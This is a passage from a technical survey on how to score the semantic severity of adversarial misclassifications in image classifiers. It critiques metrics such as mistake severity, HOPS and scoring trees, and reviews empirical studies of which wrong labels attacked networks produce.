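The ranking of A and B also depends on the exact distances. If near errors have distance d, then S is 20d + 10 for A and 60d for B, so B has the lower score only when d is below 0.25. At d = 0.3, A scores 16 and B scores 18. On the toy tree of cats, dogs and trucks, the cat–dog distance is a third of the cat–truck distance by height of the lowest common ancestor, so A would have the lower score. If each level of the tree tripled the distance instead of adding 1, the ratio would be one ninth and B would have the lower score, even though both versions put the pairs of classes in the same order. C beats A under both versions, and under any other distance that rates far errors as worse than near ones.

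### Averages over errors and averages over images

Mistake severity is the total distance divided by the number of errors, E, while average hierarchical distance is the same total divided by the number of images, N. If the distances are tree heights and the confusion matrix is computed on attacked images, the total is S and the average hierarchical distance is S/N.

Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, object to both mistake severity and average hierarchical distance. Mistake severity can favour a classifier that makes many mild errors. Average hierarchical distance counts every correct answer as zero, so it tends to favour the classifier with fewer errors, even if those errors are worse. For example, on unattacked iNaturalist pictures, one method they tested had a severity of 1.82, against 2.39 for ordinary training, but it got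 74.7% of the pictures wrong, against 36.4%. Multiplying severity by error rate gives average distances of 1.36 and 0.87, which reverses the ranking.

The two scores can also disagree when classifiers are nearly equal. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compares several variants of a classifier that matches pictures to text descriptions. On food photographs, one variant had an accuracy of 90.81%, a severity of 2.45 and an average distance of 0.23. Another had 91.39%, 2.51 and 0.22. The second variant made fewer errors, but they were slightly further from the correct class on average. Its severity was therefore higher, because severity averages over errors only, while its average distance over all images was lower.

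### Errors inside the correct superclass

A simpler approach is to group the classes into superclasses, such as animals and vehicles, and report the share of errors where the predicted class is in the correct superclass. If near errors are those within a superclass, this share is 67% for Model A and 100% for Models B and C. Like mistake severity, it does not depend on the number of errors.

Garg and colleagues instead replace each predicted label with its broader category and report accuracy at every level of the tree. They calculate accuracy over all images rather than only the errors, so at the superclass level A scores 90% and B and C both score 100%. B and C differ only at the level of individual classes, where they score 40% and 70%.

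These accuracies are closely related to average hierarchical distance. If all classes lie at the same depth, the height of the lowest common ancestor is the number of levels at which the true and predicted labels fall in different categories. A cat labelled "dog" is wrong at one level of the toy tree, and a cat labelled "truck" is wrong at three. Averaging over images gives

average distance = e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …

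where e₀ is the error rate for individual classes, e₁ the error rate one level up, and so on. A report that gives the error rate at each level therefore contains everything in the average, and also shows where the errors are.

The share of errors inside a superclass should be compared with the share expected from random errors. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so five of the nine possible wrong labels for an animal are also animals, and three of the nine for a vehicle are also vehicles. If attacked images received wrong labels at random, about 47% of the errors would stay inside the correct superclass. For CIFAR-100, with its 20 groups of five classes, the figure would be about 4%. A share of 50% would therefore be close to chance on CIFAR-10 but about 12 times chance on CIFAR-100.

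### Thresholds and ranks

Mopuri and colleagues use a threshold to turn each class distance into a binary score. QI-Wup is 1 if the Wu-Palmer similarity between the labels before and after the attack is below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. QI-Vis is defined the same way, but uses the similarity between the network's templates for the two classes and a threshold of 0.1. They average each score over 10,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the label before the attack is always the true one.

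Each average is again S/N, with a distance of 0 for similar pairs and 1 for all others, so it also combines how often the attack succeeds with how far it moves the label. Mopuri and colleagues chose the thresholds so that about 95% of class pairs fall below them, so a random wrong label would count as severe about 95% of the time. A pair with a similarity of 0.69 gets the same distance as a pair at 0.1, but a pair at 0.71 gets a distance of 0. When they lowered the Wu-Palmer threshold for one network, the scores of all the attacks approached zero and became hard to tell apart.

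How networks rank can also depend on whether similarity is semantic or visual. Of the four networks Mopuri and colleagues tested, ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup and the highest QI-Vis, so it was the best or the worst depending on the score. QI-Vis uses templates from the network under test, so two networks could make the same errors and still get different scores.

Mopuri and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't use class distance. Their fooling rate at rank K is the share of images for which the attack pushes the original label out of the K most probable labels. At K = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. At higher K, it measures how thoroughly the attack removes the evidence for the original label, but not which labels replace it. An attack that lifts ten dog breeds above the correct breed would score higher than one that lifts only "truck" above it.

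### The Hier-COS objections and HOPS

AHD@k is a variant of average hierarchical distance that uses the k most probable labels instead of only the top one. For each image, it averages the distances from the true class to all k labels. Sani and Anand (2025) show in *Hier-COS* that this score can be the same for classifiers with very different accuracy. They put the top 20 labels for each CIFAR-100 test image in the best possible order, which gives 100% accuracy, and then reversed the order, which gives 0%. AHD@20 was 2.06 both times, because an average does not depend on order.

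A perfect ordering does not score 0 either, since only one of the k labels can be correct. Hierarchical precision and recall have similar problems. Both divide the number of categories that the true and predicted labels share by the number of categories for the predicted label (precision) or the true label (recall). If all classes lie at the same depth, the two are equal and amount to a rescaled average distance. Sani and Anand also reject two measures from search-engine research. Mean reciprocal rank uses only the position of the correct class. Normalized discounted cumulative gain also includes the other classes, but discounts them by their position in the list, regardless of the tree's shape.

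Their replacement is the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score, or HOPS, which compares the classifier's full ranking of the classes with the ranking the tree implies. Its calculation for one image runs as follows:

1. Give the true class rank 0, the classes nearest to it rank 1, the next nearest rank 2, and so on. Listing these ranks in order gives the ideal sequence z.
2. Sort the classes by the probability the classifier gives them, and write down their ranks in that order. This is the predicted sequence ẑ.
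3. Add up the differences between the two sequences, with a weight η for each position: s = Σ η(j) · |z(j) − ẑ(j)|. The weight is 1 for the true class's position and halves with each new rank. Within a rank, it falls in a straight line towards the next value.
4. Divide by the value of s for the reversed ideal sequence, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the picture shows a cat, and dog, horse, frog and truck are ranked from nearest to furthest. The weights are then 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the reversed sequence gives s = 5.5.

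| Classes from most to least probable | s | HOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, horse, frog, truck | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dog, cat, horse, frog, truck | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Cat, truck, dog, horse, frog | 1.94 | 0.65 |
| Truck, cat, dog, horse, frog | 4.94 | 0.10 |

For a picture of a cat, HOPS clearly separates the label "dog" from the label "truck". But it also rates a cat picture labeled "dog" above one correctly labeled "cat" if the runner-up label for the second picture is "truck". Sani and Anand say that HOPS removes the need for several metrics because it covers both accuracy and severity. This example suggests that it mixes the two at least as much as S does.

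HOPS@k uses only the first k positions, and HOPS@1 equals accuracy. The scores for longer lists depend heavily on labels the classifier does not return. On CIFAR-100, Sani and Anand's own method and ordinary training had almost the same accuracy (77.79% and 77.77%) and similar mistake severity (2.21 and 2.33), but their HOPS scores were 0.93 and 0.54. The two networks therefore order the classes differently, which might matter under attack because untargeted attacks tend to favour labels that are already probable. Sani and Anand tested only unattacked pictures, so it is an open question whether a high HOPS predicts milder errors under attack.

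### Scoring trees

The distances in S can come from a tree whose branches the tester has weighted by hand. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) call this a scoring tree in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*. The weights along any path from the root to a final class must add up to 1. The paper's basic score, L, gives a prediction credit for the part of its path from the root that it shares with the true class.

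On the toy tree, the path to "cat" has three edges, which run from the root to "animal", "carnivore" and "cat" in turn. If their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a cat labelled "dog" scores 0.9, because the paths to "cat" and "dog" share the first two edges. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.4. A cat labelled "truck" scores 0 with either set of weights.

Lanus and colleagues want testers to choose the tree and its weights to suit the application, which explicitly builds the harm of each error into the distances. They point out that in work on DNA, calling a house cat a "dog" may be worse than calling it a "jaguar", but that this is probably not so for a wildlife camera used in animal control.

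A further score, LPP, adds a penalty for the parts of the two paths that differ. If R is the shared weight and P the weight that lies on only one of the paths, then

LPP = (R − P + 2) / 3

If both labels are final classes, P is 2(1 − R) and the formula reduces to R. The penalty therefore changes nothing for an ordinary image classifier, which returns only final classes. Two other versions divide LPP by the highest possible value for the true or the predicted label, which also changes nothing because that value is 1 for any final class. For these classifiers, the average of each score over all images is 1 − S/N, where the scoring tree sets the distances in S to 1 − R.

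The versions differ when a classifier may also return a general label such as "feline". Lanus and colleagues tested this on invented classifiers with 11 labels at several levels and 100 samples per label. A cautious classifier usually answered with a broader category than the true one, and an aggressive one usually answered with a narrower category or a sibling. Both were correct 18% of the time. They were compared on the score divided by the true label's maximum. The aggressive classifier scored higher (0.98 against 0.96) when most of the weight was near the root, but the cautious one scored higher (0.89 against 0.74) when most of the weight was near the final classes.

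The score failed badly in one combination, which put most of the weight near the final classes and divided by the predicted label's maximum. A classifier that always gave the most distant label then scored 0.77, higher than the cautious classifier's 0.62. Lanus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise designing the tree carefully. They did not test any trained network.

### A summary without class distance

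In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarize the adversarial confusion matrix without using class distances. They set the diagonal to zero, divide each count by the number of images in its true class, and compute the spectral norm of the result. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector.

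The spectral norm is used because it limits the error rate of the worst class. For K classes, that rate is at most √K times the norm, or about 3.16 times for ten classes. In a million random ten-class matrices, the highest ratio of the worst class's error rate to the norm was 1.16, and the average was 1.06. A version of the limit for unseen images adds a term that depends on the network's weights and the amount of training data. On one CIFAR-10 network, further training with a penalty based on the norm raised the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.2% to 36.3%, while average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5%.

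The spectral norm does not depend on how dissimilar the confused classes are. If a classifier swaps cats and dogs 40% of the time and makes no other errors, the norm is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the classifier swapped cats and trucks instead, because renaming the classes does not change the norm.

The norm does depend on whether errors collect in a single label. Suppose nine of ten classes each have an error rate of 40%. If each class's errors go to a separate label, the norm is 0.4, but if all the errors go to the tenth class, it is 1.2. Mopuri and colleagues found this kind of pattern with universal perturbations, which change every picture in the same way. Under one such attack, GoogLeNet's labels for 50,000 ImageNet pictures covered only 17% of the classes. The norm could therefore usefully supplement a distance-based score, but it can't replace one.

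### The shape of the tree

In many taxonomies, some classes have no close neighbours, so any error on them counts as severe. Sani and Anand use 100 aircraft classes in a tree where the greatest distance is 3. The nearest other class is at distance 1 for 46 of them, at distance 2 for 41 and at distance 3 for 13, so every error on those 13 has the maximum severity. If errors were equally common in all classes, mistake severity could not fall below 1.67 even if each error went to the nearest class. A network with ordinary training had a severity of 2.09, which is 1.09 above the smallest distance in the tree but only 0.42 above this minimum.

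Severity scores are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the shape of the class tree. In Sani and Anand's experiments, ordinary training gave a severity of 2.33 on CIFAR-100 and 6.95 on the 608-class subset of ImageNet, whose tree is deeper and more uneven. Dividing by the height of the tree would not solve the problem, because the classes would still be unevenly spaced.

A classifier can also score better by favouring classes that have many close neighbours. *InformedXRD* (2026), on classifying crystals from X-ray patterns, warns that a short average distance may reflect a bias towards low-symmetry groups, because these are close to many others. With distances of 0.2 within a CIFAR-10 superclass and 1 between superclasses, a program that labels every picture "dog" has a severity of 0.56 and one that labels every picture "truck" has 0.73, although both are right 10% of the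 time and neither has learned which classes are similar.

### Class imbalance and direction

If the test set has more images of some classes than others, raw counts give the common classes more influence. Suppose it contains 900 cats and 100 trucks, and an attack makes the classifier label 20% of the cats "dog" and 50% of the trucks "cat". With distances of 0.2 and 1, S is 36 + 50 = 86, and severity is 86/230, or 0.37. Converting each row to shares first, so that both classes count equally, gives a severity of 0.54/0.70, or 0.77, for the same classifier and attack. CIFAR-10's test set is balanced, but collections of photographs from the wild often aren't.

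An uneven mix of classes can have a similar effect even when each class has the same number of images. Mopuri and colleagues point out that about 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs. Confusions between breeds can therefore make up a large share of all errors and lower the average severity, regardless of how the classifier handles the other classes.

When the distances are symmetric, S becomes

S = Σ c(i, j) · [m(i, j) + m(j, i)], summed over each pair once

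With a symmetric distance, the score depends only on the total number of errors between two classes, not on which class was mistaken for the other. Mistake severity and the superclass share have the same limitation, as do scoring trees whose labels are all final classes. *InformedXRD* uses a symmetric distance but also reports the direction of the errors.

### The attack that fills the matrix

The same network's errors can score as mild or severe depending on the attack. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary and usually just swaps the two most probable labels. When Mopuri and colleagues tested it on 10,000 images, it never pushed the original label below third place. DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner generally produced the lowest QI-Wup and QI-Vis scores, while universal perturbations produced much higher ones. Among attacks that compute a separate perturbation for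 each image, one that targets the least probable label was the most severe by QI-Wup.

For ResNet-152, the area under the curve of fooling rates at different ranks was 0.02 with DeepFool and 0.71 with PGD. With PGD, the area ranged only from 0.68 to 0.83 across the four networks, so the choice of attack mattered far more than the network. Part of the gap between attacks may come from perturbation size, because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed cap, while the other attacks had a cap of 10.

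A single attack can miss a perturbation that would produce a more distant label, so the S it yields is a lower bound on the highest S possible within the cap. Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the most distant wrong label found for each image.

Mistake severity, by contrast, can fall when an attack adds errors. Suppose a stronger attack on Model A leaves its 30 errors unchanged and adds 30 near ones. S rises from 14 to 20, but severity falls from 0.47 to 0.33, although no image has a better label than before. Low severity under a strong attack may therefore simply mean that the attack added many mild errors. S doesn't have this flaw, which is a point in its favour despite its other problems.

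### What a fair report should contain

The error rate and the mistake severity are the most important figures and should be reported together. S or the average distance can be added as a total, but should not appear alone. To support a claim that a method moves errors to classes closer to the true one, researchers should compare classifiers with nearly equal error rates under the same attack. Garg and colleagues set a similar standard for unattacked pictures, where the total distance should fall without an increase in the number of errors.

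A report should also give the number of errors at each distance. One classifier is better than another, however the tester spaces the distances, if it makes no more errors at or beyond every distance and fewer at or beyond some. C is better than A by this test, but B is not. The counts can also show when an average is misleading. On the ImageNet subset, Garg and colleagues found that four methods had lower severity than theirs but made many more errors at every distance.

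Researchers need to state which tree or network the distances come from, which formula turns it into numbers, and whether each class counts equally. It helps to include the score that random wrong labels would get, and to repeat the comparison with the distances spaced differently. For ten classes, there is little reason to leave out the confusion matrix itself. For larger sets, researchers can separately list the pairs of classes known to be dangerous to confuse, with errors in both directions.

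A report should also state the cap on the attack's perturbation size, the number of steps, and whether the test includes pictures that the classifier already got wrong. It should give results for both a strong untargeted attack and one that targets distant classes, because neither result can be inferred from the other.

Finally, differences in severity are often small, so researchers should train each classifier several times. In Sani and Anand's CIFAR-100 results, the two methods with the best HOPS had severities of 2.21 ± 0.017 and 2.24 ± 0.019 over five runs, and these ranges overlap.

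## Observations of where errors fall in attacked classifiers

Several groups have attacked classifiers trained without regard to distances between classes and examined the resulting wrong labels. Most errors were fairly close to the true class, but the distance depended heavily on the attack and the kind of object pictured. Some of the numbers look less striking when compared with chance.

### Attacks carried from one network to another

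The largest count comes from Ozbulak and colleagues. They started with 19,025 ImageNet validation pictures that seven networks all classified correctly. Five were convolutional (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two were vision transformers, a newer design that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. They computed each perturbation on one network and tested the attacked picture on the others. An attack transfers if it also fools one of these other networks. They collected 289,244 attacked pictures that transferred, 173,549 made with PGD and the rest with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

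The attacks targeted a chosen class on the first network, but any wrong label from the second network counted as a success. About 71% of these wrong labels were already among the second network's five most probable labels for the unmodified image. The correct label ranked first, so only four wrong labels could qualify, and a wrong label chosen at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time. The two most probable wrong labels accounted for 59.6% of the errors. Transferred attacks therefore seem to do little more than push the second network towards a label it already ranked highly, whatever class the attacker targeted.

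Ozbulak and colleagues give the count behind the 71% as 215,717, but that is 74.6% of 289,244. Their table has 71.1%, which would match a count of 205,717, so one digit of the published count is probably wrong.

They also used WordNet to see how many errors stayed within the same group of classes. For canines, 84.6% did. But 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are canines, so random wrong labels would stay within the group 12.9% of the time. The table compares some of their results with chance rates calculated in the same way from the number of classes in each group.

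| Group | Classes | Errors within the group | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 22 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Durable goods | 13 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 7 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |

Felines have a much lower share than canines but are much further above chance. The ratio to chance is also biased, because it cannot exceed 7.7 for a group as large as the canines. Dog pictures have a disproportionate influence on the totals, making up 13% of the source pictures but 18% of the attacked pictures that transferred, presumably because so many classes are similar to any given dog.

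A score based on WordNet fits the results for mechanisms worst. Only 1.6% of the errors stayed within the group, yet 63.8% went to one of the second network's top five labels, so the score would treat most errors as distant even though that network ranked them as close. WordNet may group these objects by what they do rather than how they look.

At the top of the hierarchy, about 10% of the errors on organisms (14,756 attacked pictures) were labels for something that is not an organism.

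The experiment used a perturbation cap of 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, because Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many attacks to transfer. It excluded every picture that any of the seven networks got wrong, so the source pictures were probably easier than average. The choice of attack made little difference, as 85.7% of errors on canine pictures stayed within the canine group for PGD and 83.2% for Carlini–Wagner.

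Even without an attack, errors tend to fall in classes close to the true one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested networks on pictures that showed only the background. Their wrong top predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the true one 7.2 to 10.9 times as often as expected by chance. Related objects often share a background, so an attack that only weakens the evidence for the object may leave the network with a related label.

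### One network under different attacks

Mopuri and colleagues tested seven attacks on four ImageNet networks and found that the attacks differed greatly in which wrong labels they produced. DeepFool mostly swaps the two most probable labels, while universal perturbations send many pictures to a small set of labels. DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's label for a mixing bowl to "eggnog", which is usually served in a bowl. Other attacks on the same picture produced labels with no such connection, such as "wool" and "viaduct".

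DeepFool and universal perturbations differ even though one of the two universal methods is built from DeepFool. That method computes a DeepFool perturbation for one picture after another, adds them up, and repeatedly shrinks the total to fit the cap. Each step moves its own picture across the nearest boundary. But the method adds the finished pattern to every picture, and there is no reason for it to point towards each picture's nearest boundary. The other universal method uses no pictures and looks for a pattern that produces strong responses throughout the network.

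It is less clear why these patterns favour a few labels. Mopuri and colleagues repeat an earlier hypothesis that the favoured classes occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points. If a classifier gives the same few labels to pictures of everything, most of its errors will be between unrelated classes.

Mopuri and colleagues also examined 800 pictures from 117 dog classes on GoogLeNet. Attacks computed separately for each picture often changed the predicted label from one breed to another, and the researchers report a rate above 85% for some of the strongest attacks, including PGD. Ozbulak and colleagues found a similar rate for canines, although their attacks had to transfer between networks. Even universal perturbations, which tend to push predictions toward a few labels, caused some dogs to be classified as other breeds.

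PGD nevertheless caused more semantic damage than DeepFool across all the pictures. An attack can thus cause little semantic damage on pictures of dogs but much more on classes with few closely related classes.

### Where adversarial training loses accuracy

Adversarial training might change which classes a network confuses as well as how often it errs. Terzi and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing two confusion matrices:

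G = |C_pgd − C_ce|

C_pgd is the matrix of a network trained on PGD attacks, and C_ce is that of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The subtraction and the absolute value apply to each entry separately. Terzi and colleagues call G the accuracy gap. They do not specify in the definition whether the test pictures were attacked, but they discuss the accuracy that networks lose on unattacked pictures because of adversarial training. G is therefore probably evidence about a side effect of the defence, and only indirectly about errors under attack.

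They report that G is larger for classes that are closer together:

| Dataset | Classes | Correlation of G with distance | Source of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | −0.88 | Boundaries of a linear classifier |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.65 | WordNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.35 | WordNet |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | −0.22 | WordNet |

They conclude that robust networks mostly lose the ability to make fine distinctions. This may well be true, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

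Because G contains absolute values, an entry of 3 for birds labelled "airplane" could mean that adversarial training added three such errors or that it removed three. The robust network makes more errors in total, so most of the changes are probably additions, but G does not show which ones.

The diagonal is a more serious problem. Each picture that the robust network no longer classifies correctly changes a diagonal entry, while the resulting errors are spread over many other entries. Diagonal entries of G are therefore usually large, and since the distance from a class to itself is always 0, they produce a negative correlation on their own. Terzi and colleagues do not mention leaving out the diagonal, and they refer to it when they explain the minus sign.

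The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose adversarial training lowers the accuracy on every class by the same amount, and the new errors are spread evenly over all the wrong labels, near and far. Over the full matrix, the correlation between G and distance is then

r = −1 / √(1 + K · v²)

where K is the number of classes and v is the standard deviation of the distances between different classes, divided by their mean. If v is 0.3, r is −0.73 for 10 classes, −0.32 for 100 and −0.23 for 200. These values are close to the reported −0.65, −0.35 and −0.22, although the errors in this example have nothing to do with distance.

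The true value of v may be different, so the example does not prove that the diagonal explains all of the correlation, but it weakens one of the paper's arguments. Terzi and colleagues defend the low correlation for Tiny ImageNet by noting that two random 200 by 200 matrices would have a correlation near zero. That comparison is unfair because the two matrices in the paper both have a special diagonal. Recalculating the correlation without the diagonal entries would show how much of it remains.

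The MNIST result should also be treated separately, because its distances came from classifier boundaries rather than WordNet. Terzi and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to this difference. Comparing −0.88 with −0.65 therefore cannot show that the effect of adversarial training is more closely related to distance for digits than for photographs.

Individual entries in their matrices are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, the gap is visible for birds and airplanes, which WordNet places far apart. On CIFAR-100, one cluster contains "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl", and another contains "bridge", "skyscraper", "house", "castle" and "road". Seals and otters also stand out. On MNIST, 4 and 9 are the most similar pair, while 0 and 1 hardly interfere with each other.

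The two-class tests avoid the problems with the sign and the diagonal. Adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy in telling cats from dogs but had little effect on accuracy in telling airplanes from horses, as one would expect if robust training mainly harms fine distinctions. Two pairs are a small sample, though. Cats and dogs are also hard to tell apart in such small pictures, sometimes even for people, so the tests do not separate the effect of similarity from that of general difficulty.

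It is also unclear why the accuracy has to fall. Terzi and colleagues point out that the perturbations used in training are much smaller than the smallest distance between any two pictures in the dataset. These perturbations can't turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same picture, so a sufficiently good classifier could in principle label both correctly under attack. The loss of accuracy for similar classes may come from the limits of current networks and training methods rather than from the data.

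### Confusion within superclasses

Two studies from 2021 examined adversarially trained networks under attack. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, STL-10 (a small photograph collection much like CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They plotted the adversarial confusion matrix for each.

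When attacks caused errors on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the classifiers mostly mistook animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. On STL-10, they almost never mistook attacked dogs for trucks. The house numbers have no superclasses, but the classifiers often confused digits with similar shapes, such as 6 and 8. Tian and colleagues describe all six matrices as roughly symmetric, meaning that if an attack often turns class A into class B, it often turns B into A.

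Robust accuracy varied greatly between classes. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it was 71.6% for cars and 25.3% for cats under PGD. Tian and colleagues repeated the test with four training methods and five attacks. Cats had the lowest accuracy and cars the highest in all 20 combinations, so these differences seem to depend more on the dataset than on the details of the defence.

This imbalance affects how a stronger attack changes severity scores. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the network's scores before the softmax, which lowered the robust accuracy of one defence from 58.2% to 54.3%. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points for deer and 9.1 for cats, but by only 0.9 for cars. If the additional misclassified deer and cats were mistaken for other animals, as most are, the stronger attack would have lowered the average severity.

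Tian and colleagues suspect that backgrounds contribute to these confusions, and they made the weakest class more robust by changing the background of its pictures. This fits the results on background-only pictures and suggests that some errors that look semantic come from the background.

A strong attack defeats an ordinary network across almost all classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), a 40-step PGD attack on ImageNet gave an ordinary network high error rates that varied little between classes. Adversarially trained networks had lower error rates, but these varied much more between classes.

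The other 2021 study tries to explain the grouping by looking inside the network. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, simplified trained networks until they became linear:

1. They removed the activation functions and the normalization layers, and replaced each operation that takes a maximum with one that takes an average.
2. They computed the gradient of each class's score with respect to the picture. In a linear network, this gradient is the same for every picture, so it gives one list of pixel weights per class.
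3. They calculated the cosine between the lists for each pair of classes.

For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the cosines were close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles, and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. Networks with ordinary training separated the two groups less clearly. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in the original, unsimplified networks when they measured the distances between the classes' average internal representations. It also appeared in a classifier that was linear from the start, although that classifier correctly labeled only 29.2% of unaltered pictures.

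Two classes with similar weights are not necessarily easy to confuse. In the earlier formula for the distance to a linear boundary, nearly identical weights tend to make both the numerator and the denominator small, so the distance could be large or small; evidence about errors therefore has to come from attacks.

Bai and colleagues attacked their networks using 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. On the adversarially trained network, the success rate between superclasses fell to almost zero in some cases, while animals remained fairly easy to turn into other animals. The attack was untargeted, which tends to favour labels that are already probable, so the low rate may be partly due to the attack. They also ran targeted attacks towards each of the other nine classes, and describe targets in a different superclass as harder to reach, especially on robust models. This makes it less likely that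 the pattern comes only from the choice of attack.

These results are probably the best evidence that ordinary adversarial training gives some directional robustness on small datasets. However, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are easy cases because their classes fall into two groups that look very different. Results elsewhere are less favourable, and another training experiment found that robust models made semantically worse mistakes.

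### Labels that attract errors

Symmetric confusion would be convenient, because a distance between classes is symmetric too. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, found that some labels receive many more errors than others. They measure this with the class false positive score:

CFPS(j) = errors labelled j / all errors

The class scores add up to 1, so the average for ten classes is 0.1. For the two invented classifiers introduced at the start, "truck" received 11 of A's 120 errors and 78 of B's, so its score is 0.09 for A and 0.65 for B, although both classifiers have the same accuracy on every class.

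Medi and colleagues calculated the score for six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, including ResNet-18, WideResNet-70-16 (a very large convolutional network) and DINOv2, which learned general visual features without labels. On unaltered pictures, "airplane" and "cat" had high scores. The models were least accurate on birds, deer and dogs, but they gave those labels to relatively few pictures of other classes.

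The pattern was similar under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. Averaged over the models, deer had the fewest correct classifications, while images from many other classes were misclassified as cats. This means the confusion matrix was not symmetric. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so with a symmetric matrix, as many images would be misclassified into each class as out of it. The class with the fewest correct classifications would then also receive the most errors, but deer did not.

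The disagreement with Tian and colleagues is smaller than it may seem. They claimed only that their matrices were roughly symmetric, judging by the colours in a chart, which can look symmetric even if one column is somewhat brighter than the matching row. The two studies also used different models, which may be why cats were the weakest class in one and deer in the other. Frequent mislabelling as "cat" is also compatible with errors staying within superclasses if most of the mislabelled pictures show other animals, but Medi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for vehicles.

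Medi and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with a much smaller perturbation cap of 2/255. These succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". They suggest, without testing it, that cats vary so much in appearance that the network needs a complicated region to contain them, and that the edge of this region is close to almost every other class.

A second example comes from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light per pixel and are used to map land cover. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that, after adversarial training, classifiers misclassified samples from many classes as a single class. On one dataset that class was "meadows", and an especially large share of the errors came from bare soil. On another it was a type of vineyard. The paper links this pattern to the strong correlations between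 neighbouring wavelengths, so the pattern may not occur in ordinary photographs.

### Vision-language models and large robust classifiers

Most of these observations come from networks that are small by current standards. There is less evidence about vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The best-known is CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a horse".

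*CLIPure* (2025) reports that CLIP without adversarial training fell to 0.0% average accuracy over 13 datasets under AutoAttack. The attacked images were also more similar to the descriptions of the wrong classes than unmodified images are to their best-matching descriptions. With accuracy at zero for essentially every class, two such models would differ only in which wrong labels they give.

Several methods make CLIP more robust by training it further on attacked pictures. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with an attack on the superclass instead of the individual class. For a picture of a horse, the attack is designed to make the model reject "equine", the parent of both "horse" and "zebra". All three models did poorly on ImageNet superclasses under this attack, so their resistance to ordinary attacks did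 not protect them against attacks on the superclass.

This does not show that the models confuse horses with trucks. The superclasses were only one level above the individual classes, so a model could move a picture out of "equine" and still label it as another hoofed animal. CLIP also compares the picture directly with the word "equine", so another superclass could score higher than "equine" while "horse" still scored highest among the individual classes. Dong and colleagues did find that perturbations made against superclasses often changed the individual label too, especially when the cap was larger.

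Results for more distant targets vary widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attempts to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen picture succeeded more than 45% of the time for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger caps, but only about 2% of the time for Phi-3.5-Vision. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) found that when attacks missed their target, distant targets led to much more distant predictions than near ones.

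The most detailed recent study of large robust classifiers is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). It covers four adversarially trained ImageNet models, with robust accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and eight classes. Four classes are animals and four are vehicles, including a lion, a golden retriever, a garbage truck and a military plane. For each pair of models, the researchers searched for pictures that one model confidently assigned to one class and the other model to another. They did this by adjusting the input of BigGAN, an image-generating network, so the pictures contained object-like shapes and not just noise.

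Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each picture. The four models agreed with individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants agreed with them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people chose the same class, the models agreed with them no more often than expected by chance.

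The figure of 50% is partly a consequence of the design. The two models used to produce a picture always classify it differently, so exactly one of them matches any given person's choice, and the average over the four models has to be 50%. One model could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues found in a simulation that a model whose probabilities matched human judgements would have reached about 86%.

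The results for 17 other robust models are easier to interpret, because these models were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, and the best model did so 73.2% of the time. Participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Of the 56 ordered pairs of classes, 32 combine an animal with a vehicle, so a good part of the disagreement probably concerns classes that are far apart by any measure, although the averages do not separate these pairs from the others.

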